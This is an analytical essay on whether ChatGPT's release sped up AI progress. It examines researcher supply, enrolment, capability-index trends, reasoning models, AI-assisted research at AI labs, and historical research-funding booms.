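### Universities and conference papers

According to Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, the share of new AI doctoral graduates in the United States and Canada who took jobs in industry rose from about 41% in 2011 to about 71% in 2022. Most of this rise came before ChatGPT could have had any effect, so continued moves to industry are not necessarily a response to it. These moves also do not add to the supply of researchers, because the graduates were already AI researchers. They may be more productive at companies, which can give them far more computing than universities can, but universities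 need some of them to teach the next group.

Conference submissions are a possible measure of how many people do AI research. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received about 10,400 papers in 2022 and 21,600 in 2025, an increase of about 27% a year. Some of the authors were surely new to the field. But submissions had grown faster before, from about 3,200 in 2017 to 9,500 in 2020, and then almost stopped growing for two years. The increase after 2022 could be a return to the older trend.

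The number of papers can also rise without new researchers, since AI tools make papers quicker to write and students may submit more of them when jobs are scarce. The leading laboratories, meanwhile, publish less of their work. The number of people submitting for the first time would be a better measure of new researchers, especially if students were counted separately from people who had published in other sciences.

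### Fewer computer science students

According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), American enrolment in computer and information science fell in fall 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes. Total enrolment hardly changed. *Business Standard* reported in October 2026 that computer science enrolment had fallen over two years by 18% among undergraduates and 27% among graduate students. If ChatGPT had started an ordinary cobweb cycle, enrolment in the subject should have risen. The fall in enrolment reduces the number of potential new researchers and is unrelated to moves between employers.

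Press coverage links the drop to AI and to the loss of entry-level programming jobs. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technology fields, but also the cost of study and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. Loan limits may explain some of the fall in graduate programmes, but they do not explain why students chose other subjects such as health, where enrolment rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 2.0% at graduate level.

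Part of the decline may be the end of an earlier boom. MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes a student who, in 2022, received a brochure from a computer science college she had never heard of and enrolled there several months later. Students who started four-year degrees around then were graduating in 2026, when there were fewer jobs for beginners. Under Freeman's model, enrolment would fall at that point even if AI had not replaced any programmers, though AI may have made the fall steeper.

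Very high pay for a few hundred researchers evidently did not persuade most students to enter the field, since they have better reason to look at the jobs ordinary graduates get. In petroleum engineering, by contrast, companies raised pay for beginners.

The students who stayed away in 2026 would mostly have graduated in 2030, so their absence cannot slow research much before then. Few of them would have joined a leading laboratory anyway. Doctoral enrolment matters more, and across all subjects it fell by only 0.5%. Computer science may have done better or worse, but the figure shows no general rush into research training. If fear of AI is driving students away, a later ChatGPT would probably have had the same effect, so here too the early release only brought the loss forward.

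### Research by AI agents

AI agents may make the shortage of researchers matter less. An agent that writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results does some of the work of a junior researcher, and a company can run many copies as soon as it has the chips. The supply of this labour depends on data centres, which take at most a few years to build, rather than on degrees. A rough estimate from Cunningham and colleagues suggests that agents already help to some extent.

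AI agents that can do research could change how long an early lead lasts. If extra money hardly increases the number of AI researchers, the shortage shrinks the lead, just as a power grid that expands on a fixed schedule would. With agents, more investment can buy more research labour as well as more computing, and the chip supply becomes the main restriction.

But agents could also make the best researchers harder to replace. If agents do the routine work and people still decide which experiments are worth running, someone with good judgement can direct far more work than before. Companies would then offer that person more pay and hire fewer beginners. The pay offers of 2025 and the weak market for new graduates are consistent with this explanation. But rich companies may simply have been competing for a few well-known researchers while the market for programmers was still recovering from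 overhiring during the pandemic.

Pay for routine research work would be more informative than pay for stars. If it fell while laboratories' research output kept growing, companies would probably be replacing some of that labour with agents. Total headcount is less useful, because a company can need fewer researchers while it hires more salespeople. A direct test would be to give some research teams extra staff and others the same amount of money to spend on agents, and compare their results over a year. If the teams with agents did as well both on coding and on projects that require new ideas, the number of trained people would no longer be a tight limit on research.

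## Whether AI capabilities improved faster afterwards

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best AI systems have improved almost twice as fast since April 2024 as they did in the two years before. By then, 16 months after ChatGPT's release, chips and data centres ordered in early 2023 were coming into use. A few months later, companies released the first models trained to reason at length, which were much better at mathematics and programming. More recently, AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. Any of these could have sped up progress, and the data start only shortly before ChatGPT's release.

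### A bend in April 2024

The index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This put all the models on one scale, so they could compare models that had not been scored on any of the same benchmarks.

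The size of a point is arbitrary because Epoch AI chose to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. But the index closely follows the logarithm of the time horizon that the nonprofit METR measures, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

Epoch AI scored 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and picked out the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to those 17 scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The fit was best with the lines meeting on 8 April 2024, and the record score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 points a year afterwards.

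Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. In 90% of them, the second slope was between 1.3 and 3.1 times the first, and the bend fell between March 2023 and August 2024. The bent line also scored better than a single straight line in 80% to 90% of resamples, on two standard measures that penalise complexity. Epoch AI did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve, so progress may have sped up gradually.

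The pace has not dropped since. GPT-5 reached 150 on the index in August 2025. The record in November 2026 was 174, according to the website Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data. That is a rise of about 19 points a year.

### Eight curves and four measures

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a line without one, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves predicted later models. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its error in predicting the next six months, then added the next model and repeated the process. A curve that only fits the noise in past data does badly on this test, which is called cross-validation.

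They tried eight curves. One was a straight line, one allowed a single bend, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and all others. The other five steepened over time, from a curve that accelerates very slowly to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. They applied all eight to four measures of capability:

| Measure | Earliest date from which they made predictions | Sign of acceleration |
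|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Strong |
| METR's time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Strong |
| Index of mathematics benchmarks | September 2024 | Strong |
| Index of results on WeirdML | January 2025 | None |

Across the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several of the steepening curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The result was the same when the researchers corrected for companies releasing models more often, which can look like faster progress. But they decided to separate reasoning models after those models had already done well, which favors the separate lines, and cross-validation does not correct for this.

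WeirdML tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted its results best, which suggests no acceleration, perhaps because companies have not trained their models for such conditions. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, which companies have deliberately worked on. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change.

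### The missing years before ChatGPT

All of these predictions start more than a year after ChatGPT's release, so they are a poor basis for comparing progress before and after it. The bend in the index is hardly better. Only four of the 17 record-setting models came before ChatGPT, and Epoch AI dates them all between December 2021 and March 2022. The record rose from 104 to 119 in those few months, which is not a plausible normal pace. The scores are also rough, with a range of 104 to 122 for GPT-3.5.

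GPT-4 followed in March 2023, too soon to have been funded by the boom. The record score then rose by only 1.5 points in 13 months. Much of the slow period before the bend was therefore the first year of the boom, when new money had not yet had much effect. Comparing the 8 points a year before the bend with the 15 after it mostly compares two parts of the boom.

METR's time horizons reach further back. In the version that Epoch AI used for its 2024 comparison, GPT-3 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people about nine seconds. The figure was about five minutes for GPT-4 and about two and a quarter hours for GPT-5. The time horizon doubled every 6.5 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and every 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so on these figures the boom hardly changed the pace.

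The figures are too uncertain to show whether progress sped up. The doubling time fell from about eight months to five if GPT-4's true time horizon was at the bottom of METR's range, but rose from under six months to more than seven if it was at the top. METR's revised data run to April 2026 and give a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, according to Globaia, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The extra eight months of data make an acceleration more likely, but by then AI was helping with the research, which could also have sped up progress.

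### Extra inputs arriving late

The timing of the acceleration fits the theory that inputs bought after ChatGPT's release took effect with a delay. The computing power Nvidia sold each quarter more than doubled in spring 2023. Laboratories could have installed those chips by the end of the year, used them for experiments, and released better models in 2024.

The size of the effect is harder to match. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by 4.5 points each time training compute doubles, and they assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms has the same effect. On their rough figures, permanently doubling research inputs would eventually double that efficiency.

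Suppose the surge in chip sales permanently multiplied research inputs by 2.4, the earlier estimate for added computing capacity. The index would eventually gain about 5.7 points from better algorithms, and another 5.7 if training runs grew by the same factor. By November 2025, the record was about 11 points above where it would have been at the old pace. The surge could explain that whole gap only if both effects had fully arrived in under two years.

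Larger training runs probably did not contribute that much. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about three times as much computation to train GPT-5 as to train GPT-4, which would account for 7 of the 24 points between them. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, the extra computation would account for about 15 points. xAI's Grok 4 used perhaps eight times as much training computation as GPT-5 but scored about three points lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from better training methods and data, and from letting models use more computation on each answer.

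The boom could still have funded those improvements, because laboratories use most of their research computing for experiments rather than final training runs. But extra money for research in general should also have raised WeirdML scores. The steady trend in those scores is some evidence that a particular method mattered more than the extra money, unless companies spent nearly all of it on mathematics and programming.

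### Learning from problems with checkable answers

That method was reinforcement learning on checkable problems. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer easily. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they are called reasoning models.

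OpenAI released the first widely available reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated bend in the trend. The bend may appear early because Epoch AI fitted two lines that had to meet, so the fit could not show a sudden jump. If reasoning models caused a jump followed by a steeper rise, the best-fitting bend would come before the jump. But progress may also have sped up somewhat before o1-preview, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is not a reasoning model, raised the record by four points in May 2024.

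The idea predates the boom. In March 2022, Zelikman and colleagues published *STaR*, which described training a language model on its own written reasoning when that reasoning reached the right answer. In May 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which described training a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution. OpenAI was therefore working on closely related methods before most of the new money could have paid for chips and staff.

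The new training did not need enormous runs at first either. Epoch AI estimated that the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3 used about a tenth as much computation as the model's initial training. The essay *METR Time Horizons* uses such cases to argue that capability depends less on training compute than people had believed.

Epoch AI estimates that when the Chinese company DeepSeek turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1, it added about 18% to the training compute. The time horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 minutes for R1, although the ranges for the two models overlap. R1's total training compute was about a fifth of GPT-4's. But DeepSeek released R1 after o1 had shown that the approach worked, and repeating a discovery usually takes fewer failed experiments than making it.

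Finding the right recipe and using it at scale may have needed far more computing than the final runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithms for initial training improved efficiency by 2.5 times a year for the largest models, but by only 1.5 times for small ones. Some better algorithms may be of little use, or go unnoticed, until someone can afford a large model. Reasoning models also produce much longer answers, so serving millions of customers takes many more chips.

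The method would probably have arrived without ChatGPT, but extra computing and competition may have brought its large-scale use forward. If they brought it forward by six months, and the method accounts for the whole change from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, the lead can be calculated with the formula for an earlier boom, using the slopes of the index instead of the growth rates of inputs. The lead is 6 × (1 − 8.3/15.5), or 2.8 months, even though the chart would show progress almost doubling in speed.

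### AI research done with AI

AI's own contribution to research came too late to explain the bend. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers merged a constant amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. The amount began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2024, although Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

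AI may have caused a second acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the question. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use.

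They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic has its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale its models had been gaining about 15 points a year, and have gained about 29 a year since then. The ratio depends on how METR calculates it:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
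|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, released and internal | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

The figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic was behind in 2025 and has partly been catching up. It could also be too low, if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

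METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably had a large effect in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not among them. Anthropic's spending on computing has been quadrupling every year (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). That growth can support fast progress, but it can explain why progress accelerated only if the growth itself also accelerated.

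The evidence for the 80% is not public, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, instead estimates how much more research labour the doubling would require in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She reasons that better algorithms are only one source of capability, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, effective labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She estimates that keeping up the faster pace now takes about ten times as much effective labour, because the easier ideas run out sooner.

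Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their work by about 12, close to Cotra's estimate. But these reports only weakly support that estimate, because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) thought a similar survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

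The acceleration may also have been a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit one jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Globaia reports that writers at *Scheme* instead say METR's data fit a one-time jump just as well as a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain the jump at Mythos. If so, the jump came mostly from something else, such as a larger training run.

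AI can do much of the work without speeding up research to the same degree. According to Globaia, Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how much of each Claude did. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, doing most of a task and having a person approve the result, but none of it was fully automated. A project can't finish until people have done their part, however quickly Claude does the rest.

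Cunningham and colleagues describe the same problem as a possible "growth spurt", in which AI makes some parts of model training much more efficient and progress speeds up until it is limited by the parts AI cannot improve. By their threshold, an acceleration sustains itself only if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1. The return to research is about 1 and the response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, so the response of research to capability must be above 1/6.5, or 15% for each point on the index. The earlier estimate of 9% comes from spreading a reported fourfold gain in productivity over 16 points.

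A doubled pace is consistent with that estimate, because AI below the threshold can still make research much faster, although the pace falls again unless staff and computing keep growing. The 9% is also an average over a period when the gain was rising, so the figure for the latest models could be closer to 15%.

AI's help with research depends partly on the boom, because agents run on chips that someone has to buy. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal platform in August. With only the chips of 2022, the same models could have done much less research. Some of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI may therefore be a delayed effect of money that ChatGPT helped attract.

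### What the slope of progress can hide

If ideas get harder to find, research inputs have to keep growing just to keep progress steady. In a field whose research inputs triple every year, with λ equal to 1 and φ equal to 0 in the growth model, better algorithms would add about 7 points a year to the index, based on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. If inputs stopped growing, the gain from better algorithms would fall to about 3.4 points a year after one year and 2.2 after two.

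If an investment boom prevented this fall, the chart would show a straight line, even though the boom produced more than half of the gains from algorithms by the second year. The doubling time was nearly constant between GPT-3 and GPT-5. The boom may have prevented a fall in that period, or it may have had little effect.

A one-time increase in research inputs is also easy to miss. If inputs doubled permanently, better algorithms would eventually add 4.5 points to the index, or about three and a half months of progress at the pace since 2024. That gain would arrive over several years, and the range for a single model's score is often wider than 4.5 points.

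However, benchmark scores can also start rising faster for reasons unrelated to a surge in investment. Researchers may find a good method with the staff and chips they already have. Companies may concentrate on the skills that benchmarks measure, so that scores rise faster than ability at other work. They may also let models use more computation per answer, which raises scores but makes each answer more expensive.

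Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this includes the abilities that matter most for AI research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR noted that models increasingly reach the top of the benchmarks Anthropic uses. When most tests in an index are too easy for the newest models, the index's slope depends on the few that are still difficult, which are often the ones companies are working hardest to solve.

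## Earlier surges of research funding and what they left behind

The boom that followed ChatGPT is still going, so nobody can yet say whether investment and hiring in AI will stay higher or fall back. Several earlier surges, in AI and in other fields, have ended. Some left a larger field behind, and others left many trained people competing for too few jobs.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

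An expert system is a program that applies a large set of if-then rules, collected from human specialists, to a narrow problem. In 1980 the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation began using one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. By the mid-1980s XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, and other firms wanted their own expert systems.

In 1981 Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason by logic, on which Japan spent about $400 million. American officials had already seen Japanese firms gain on American ones in memory chips. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. The commercial boom was larger. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook describes an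 industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, roughly doubling every year.

The slump began in 1987, when the market for Lisp machines, computers built specially for AI programs, collapsed because cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work. Expert systems also proved expensive to maintain, because every new product needed new rules. At about the same time, a new manager at DARPA cut the agency's spending on AI. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992, having produced working parallel computers that almost nobody bought.

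Rule-based software survived in business, often under other names, and Strategic Computing funded useful work on parallel computing. But today's leading AI systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, so much of the research of the 1980s contributed little to them. In the growth model, only research that helps to reach a milestone should count towards it. The expert-systems boom probably brought forward the arrival of modern language models only slightly.

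Without XCON or Japan's project, something else would probably have set off a boom in expert systems soon afterwards. Researchers had built several expert systems before XCON, and DARPA's staff were already planning a large computing programme before Japan's project helped them persuade Congress to fund it. A later boom would have led to the same maintenance costs and would probably have ended the same way.

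### AlexNet

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in an annual image-recognition contest. The network could make five guesses about what each picture showed, and all five were wrong for 15.3% of the pictures. The next-best entry got 26.2% wrong. The researchers had trained AlexNet in less than a week on two graphics cards made for computer games.

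Companies began to hire the people who understood the method. Google bought the three researchers' new company in 2013, Facebook set up a laboratory under the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun later that year, and Google bought DeepMind in early 2014. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon. This hiring took teachers away from universities just as more students wanted to learn the subject.

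Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable models doubled about every 20 months until around 2010, and about every six months after that. The faster growth has lasted for more than a decade. Google, Facebook and the Chinese search company Baidu could use image and speech recognition in products that already made money, so they could pay for the research without waiting for a new market to develop.

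AlexNet is therefore the best candidate among these cases for an advance that made a field grow faster long afterward. But it may not deserve most of the credit, because other changes came first. Epoch AI places the change in training compute about two years before AlexNet, although the date is uncertain because there are few models from those years. Neural networks trained on graphics cards had already won smaller image contests in 2011, and several companies had found that neural networks greatly improved speech recognition. Without AlexNet, another result would probably have convinced the same companies within a year or two.

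The formula T(1 − n/n′) gives a rough estimate of the effect. If AlexNet brought the change forward by one year, and the field's inputs grew as fast as training compute did, the lead would settle at about eight months, even though the chart would show growth more than tripling.

### AlphaGo and China's plan

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would spend a trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. That July, China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

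There is some direct evidence that AlphaGo influenced the plan. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government told *The New York Times* in 2017 that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on the country's politicians. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that prompted a rush of American spending on science.

China's "Internet Plus" policy listed AI as a priority in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo's match in Seoul in March 2016. Several ministries issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, which they had probably begun to draft before the match. The White House published reports on AI that October, and these could also have prompted Chinese officials to act. AI was already a priority for the Chinese government, and AlphaGo probably made it a higher one. Government drafts and budgets from before the match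 would show how much higher, but they are not public.

The plan's effect on inputs is also hard to measure, because its main targets were for the size of the industry. The data firm CB Insights found that Chinese companies received 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, up from 11% in 2016. A few very large deals made up much of that increase, and some investors were responding to strong demand for face recognition. Training may have been a more lasting result. China's education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate degrees in AI in 2019 and another 180 in 2020. The first students graduated in 2023, seven years after the match in Seoul.

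### A research budget doubled in five years

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American academic research in biology and medicine, received one of the fastest budget increases of any large research agency. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) examines this increase. A bipartisan coalition in Congress wanted to double the NIH budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration chose to do it in five. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 76% after general inflation, or 66% after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research, which rose faster.

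The budget then rose by only 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and did not rise at all in the next two years. By 2007 inflation had reduced its value by 6.6% from the 2004 level, and forecasters expected the loss to reach 13.4% by 2009.

Those figures imply that the surge had nearly vanished when set against the earlier trend. In the decade before the doubling, NIH funding grew by 40% after inflation, or about 3.4% a year. Had it kept growing at that rate from 1998, it would have been 45% higher by 2009. The forecast for 2009 amounts to about 52% above 1998, only 5% more than the old trend. (Congress then gave the NIH about $10 billion in temporary extra money as part of its response to the financial crisis.)

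The coalition originally proposed doubling the budget over ten years, which would have brought it to about $28 billion in 2008, almost exactly where the five-year doubling and the freeze left it. The faster doubling paid for research sooner but did not make the budget permanently larger. If both budgets had grown smoothly, the faster one would have provided about $38 billion more over the ten years, or about 16 months of spending at the 2008 level. If every dollar had bought the same amount of research and the budget had then stopped growing, the faster doubling would have put the field about 16 months ahead.

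The money probably bought less research because it was spent quickly. Freeman and Van Reenen point to disruption as well as the effect of research funding on pay. They assume that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one, so a gradual increase gets more research from the same money. They found little sign of a jump in output. American laboratories' biomedical publications grew at a steady rate after 1999, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of American scientific articles.

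Jacob and Lefgren compared scientists who had only just won or only just missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000. The two groups should have been about equally able, so any difference in their later publications would show the effect of the money, and the difference was small. Scientists who missed a grant may have found other funding, though, and nearly all of these grants came before the doubling of the NIH budget. Nobody knows what American biologists would have published without the doubling.

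The doubling did the most harm to people at the start of their careers. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which the number of researchers each year equals the newcomers plus those who stayed from the year before. If 5% of a field's 1,000 researchers leave each year, the field needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To grow by half in five equal yearly steps, it must take on 150 newcomers in the first year, rising to 170 in the fifth. Once it has 1,500 researchers, it needs only 75 a year to stay at that size, so openings for newcomers fall by more than half even though the field has not shrunk. If it grows by the same amount over 20 years, it never needs more than 99 newcomers a year, and the drop at the end is much smaller.

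The number of biology postdocs, researchers with doctorates who work in someone else's laboratory, rose quickly while the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) doubled, but the number of scientists leading NIH-funded laboratories barely changed. Many of the new postdocs were foreign, and about half of the foreign postdocs had earned their doctorates abroad. Applications kept rising after the budget stopped growing, and the share of new proposals that the NIH approved fell from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006. Scientists responded by writing more proposals for each grant they won, which took time away from research. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s could expect to do so.

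### The research boom of the 1990s

Industrial research in the United States grew quickly at about the same time. According to *The Boom in Industry Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, companies' research spending rose from $97 billion in 1994 to a projected $166 billion in 1999, or about 11% a year before adjusting for inflation. One explanation is that new technologies, above all the internet, gave companies more things worth researching. Another is that companies could raise money from investors more easily.

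Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009), in *Financing Innovation and Growth*, found strong evidence for the second explanation. They estimated how high-tech companies' research spending responded to their cash flow and to the money they raised by selling shares. Both had significant effects at young companies but not at mature ones, and the effects at young companies were large enough for changes in the supply of finance to explain most of the boom.

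In *Public Entrants, Public Equity Finance and Creative Destruction in the High-Tech Sector*, Brown and Petersen (2007) compared companies in six American industries, including drugs, computers and electronic components, from 1970 to 2004. Among companies that had gone public since 1970, each extra dollar raised by selling shares was associated with about 15 cents more research spending in the same year. They found no such link among companies that went public earlier. The estimates account for good and bad years in each industry, so a discovery that helped every drug company equally could not explain the difference.

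The research spending of newer companies rose and fell with the money they raised from shares, while that of older companies changed little. The index of the Nasdaq, the exchange where most of the newer companies sold their shares, rose from 1,574 at the start of 1998 to above 5,000 in 2000, then fell to about 1,100 by August 2002. A discovery that mainly helped young companies could also produce this pattern, but a loss of funding is more likely than young companies alone suddenly running out of good ideas just as share prices fell.

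Young high-tech companies in continental Europe also sold many more shares in the late 1990s, but their research did not respond as it did at young British companies. In the United States, the stock-market bubble made the research boom larger and probably longer, but it cannot have started the boom, since research spending was rising fast several years before share prices took off.

*Research and Development*, a chapter in a US government survey of science funding, records that American research spending fell in 2002, for the first time in almost 50 years, and then grew faster in 2003 and 2004. Brown and Petersen count 1,931 companies that joined the stock market in the six industries between 1970 and 2004, of which 1,034 were still listed in 2004. By 2000 the newer companies did more than half of all research in five of the six industries. Telecommunications companies had also laid optical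 cables far ahead of demand during the bubble, and these cables made later internet services cheaper to run.

The supply of new companies did not recover as well. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2015) found that fast-growing young companies became rarer in the United States after 2000. Participants at a workshop described in the National Academies' *Investor Exits, Innovation, and Entrepreneurial Firm Growth* (2009) disagreed about the reason. Some thought the bubble had hidden a gradual and continuing rise in the formation of new companies. If so, most of the new companies would have appeared anyway, somewhat later. Others thought the crash had ended a real boom, in which case the bubble may have left the economy without companies that slower investment would have created.

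### Start-ups funded in hot markets

If investors merely lowered their standards during a boom, the extra money would buy little progress. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, compared start-ups funded in busy quarters with those funded in quieter ones. They followed 12,285 American start-ups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2004 until the end of 2010.

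| | Funded in busy quarters | Funded in quieter quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Start-ups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that joined the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Average value on joining | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents within three years of first funding* | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Citations per patent* | 8.4 | 5.5 |

\* Only companies that later joined the stock market.

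Companies funded in busy quarters failed more often than those funded in quiet ones, but were worth more when they succeeded, as one would expect if investors were making riskier bets. If investors had been backing worse companies, the successful ones would have been worth less. The difference in value held among companies that went public in the same year, so high share prices at the time do not explain it. A busy quarter produced about 21 companies that went public, against 12 for a quiet one.

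The same investment firms also backed riskier companies in busy periods than in quiet ones, and this was clearest among the most experienced firms. Start-ups that less experienced investors backed in busy periods failed slightly more often than those they backed in quiet periods, though the difference could be chance, and the successes were not clearly larger.

Good ideas attract money, so start-ups funded in busy periods might have been more inventive whatever investors did. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore looked for changes in funding that were unrelated to new technology. Pension funds and university endowments often set one total for investment in private companies, covering both venture capital and buyout funds, which buy established businesses. When buyout funds raise a lot of money, venture capital tends to grow a year or two later. Start-ups funded in these periods showed the same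 pattern even more strongly. This is good evidence that money changes which ideas investors try, provided that the flow into buyout funds does not predict inventions two years ahead.

A boom can pay for experiments that a slower flow of money would never have funded. If one of them starts a new line of research, the field may gain more than an earlier start. Patents and share prices cannot show how often this happens, because someone else might have made the same discovery soon afterwards.

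### Why some surges last

Revenue helped most when it came from using the technology. XCON saved its owner money, but many later buyers of expert systems were paying to find out whether the systems would work, and they stopped when the systems didn't. Search and advertising companies used neural networks every day in services that were already profitable. The NIH had no revenue, so its budget stopped growing when Congress shifted its priorities. For AI companies today, total customer spending is therefore less informative than how much of it comes from customers who have used the product for years and keep paying.

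Equipment prolongs a surge if the next method can use it. Lisp machines were of little use for anything but running Lisp, while graphics cards worked for games, neural networks and scientific computing. Optical cable stays useful for decades, but AI chips become outdated much faster. If new chips give 30% more computing for the same money each year, a five-year-old chip provides about a quarter of the computing its original price would now buy. After a crash, data center buildings and their power connections would keep more of their value than the chips.

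With trained people, cause and effect are harder to separate. Many researchers trained during the doubling of the NIH budget could not find a permanent research post, while people who learned to build neural networks after 2012 kept finding employers. But the latter stayed in the field largely because the funding continued. A large group of trained people can also make a slump worse, because more of them compete for the same grants.

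A change in the rules can have a longer-lasting effect than any of these. Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2021), in *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, trace the growth of American venture capital to 1979, when the government made clear that pension funds could invest a small part of their money in risky assets. Pension funds remained a source of venture capital through the several booms and crashes that followed. If a visible AI advance led to a similar change, such as a permanent public research programme, its effect could outlast the excitement. But a later advance might have brought about the same change.

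These cases are famous because a lot of money followed the initial advance, so they make such surges look much more common than they are. GPT-3 drew little new investment at first, and many less important advances must have drawn none and been forgotten. The cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. The surge after AlexNet had early revenue, reusable equipment and people who stayed, while the expert systems boom was weaker on all three, so comparing the two cannot show which mattered most.

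Janeway and colleagues describe research on 46 new products, from cars to penicillin, which found that a rush of new companies was regularly followed by a wave of closures. This pattern appeared well before the venture capital industry existed, and it can occur simply because customers settle on one design. A wave of failures among AI start-ups would therefore not prove that investors had been irrational or that research was about to shrink.

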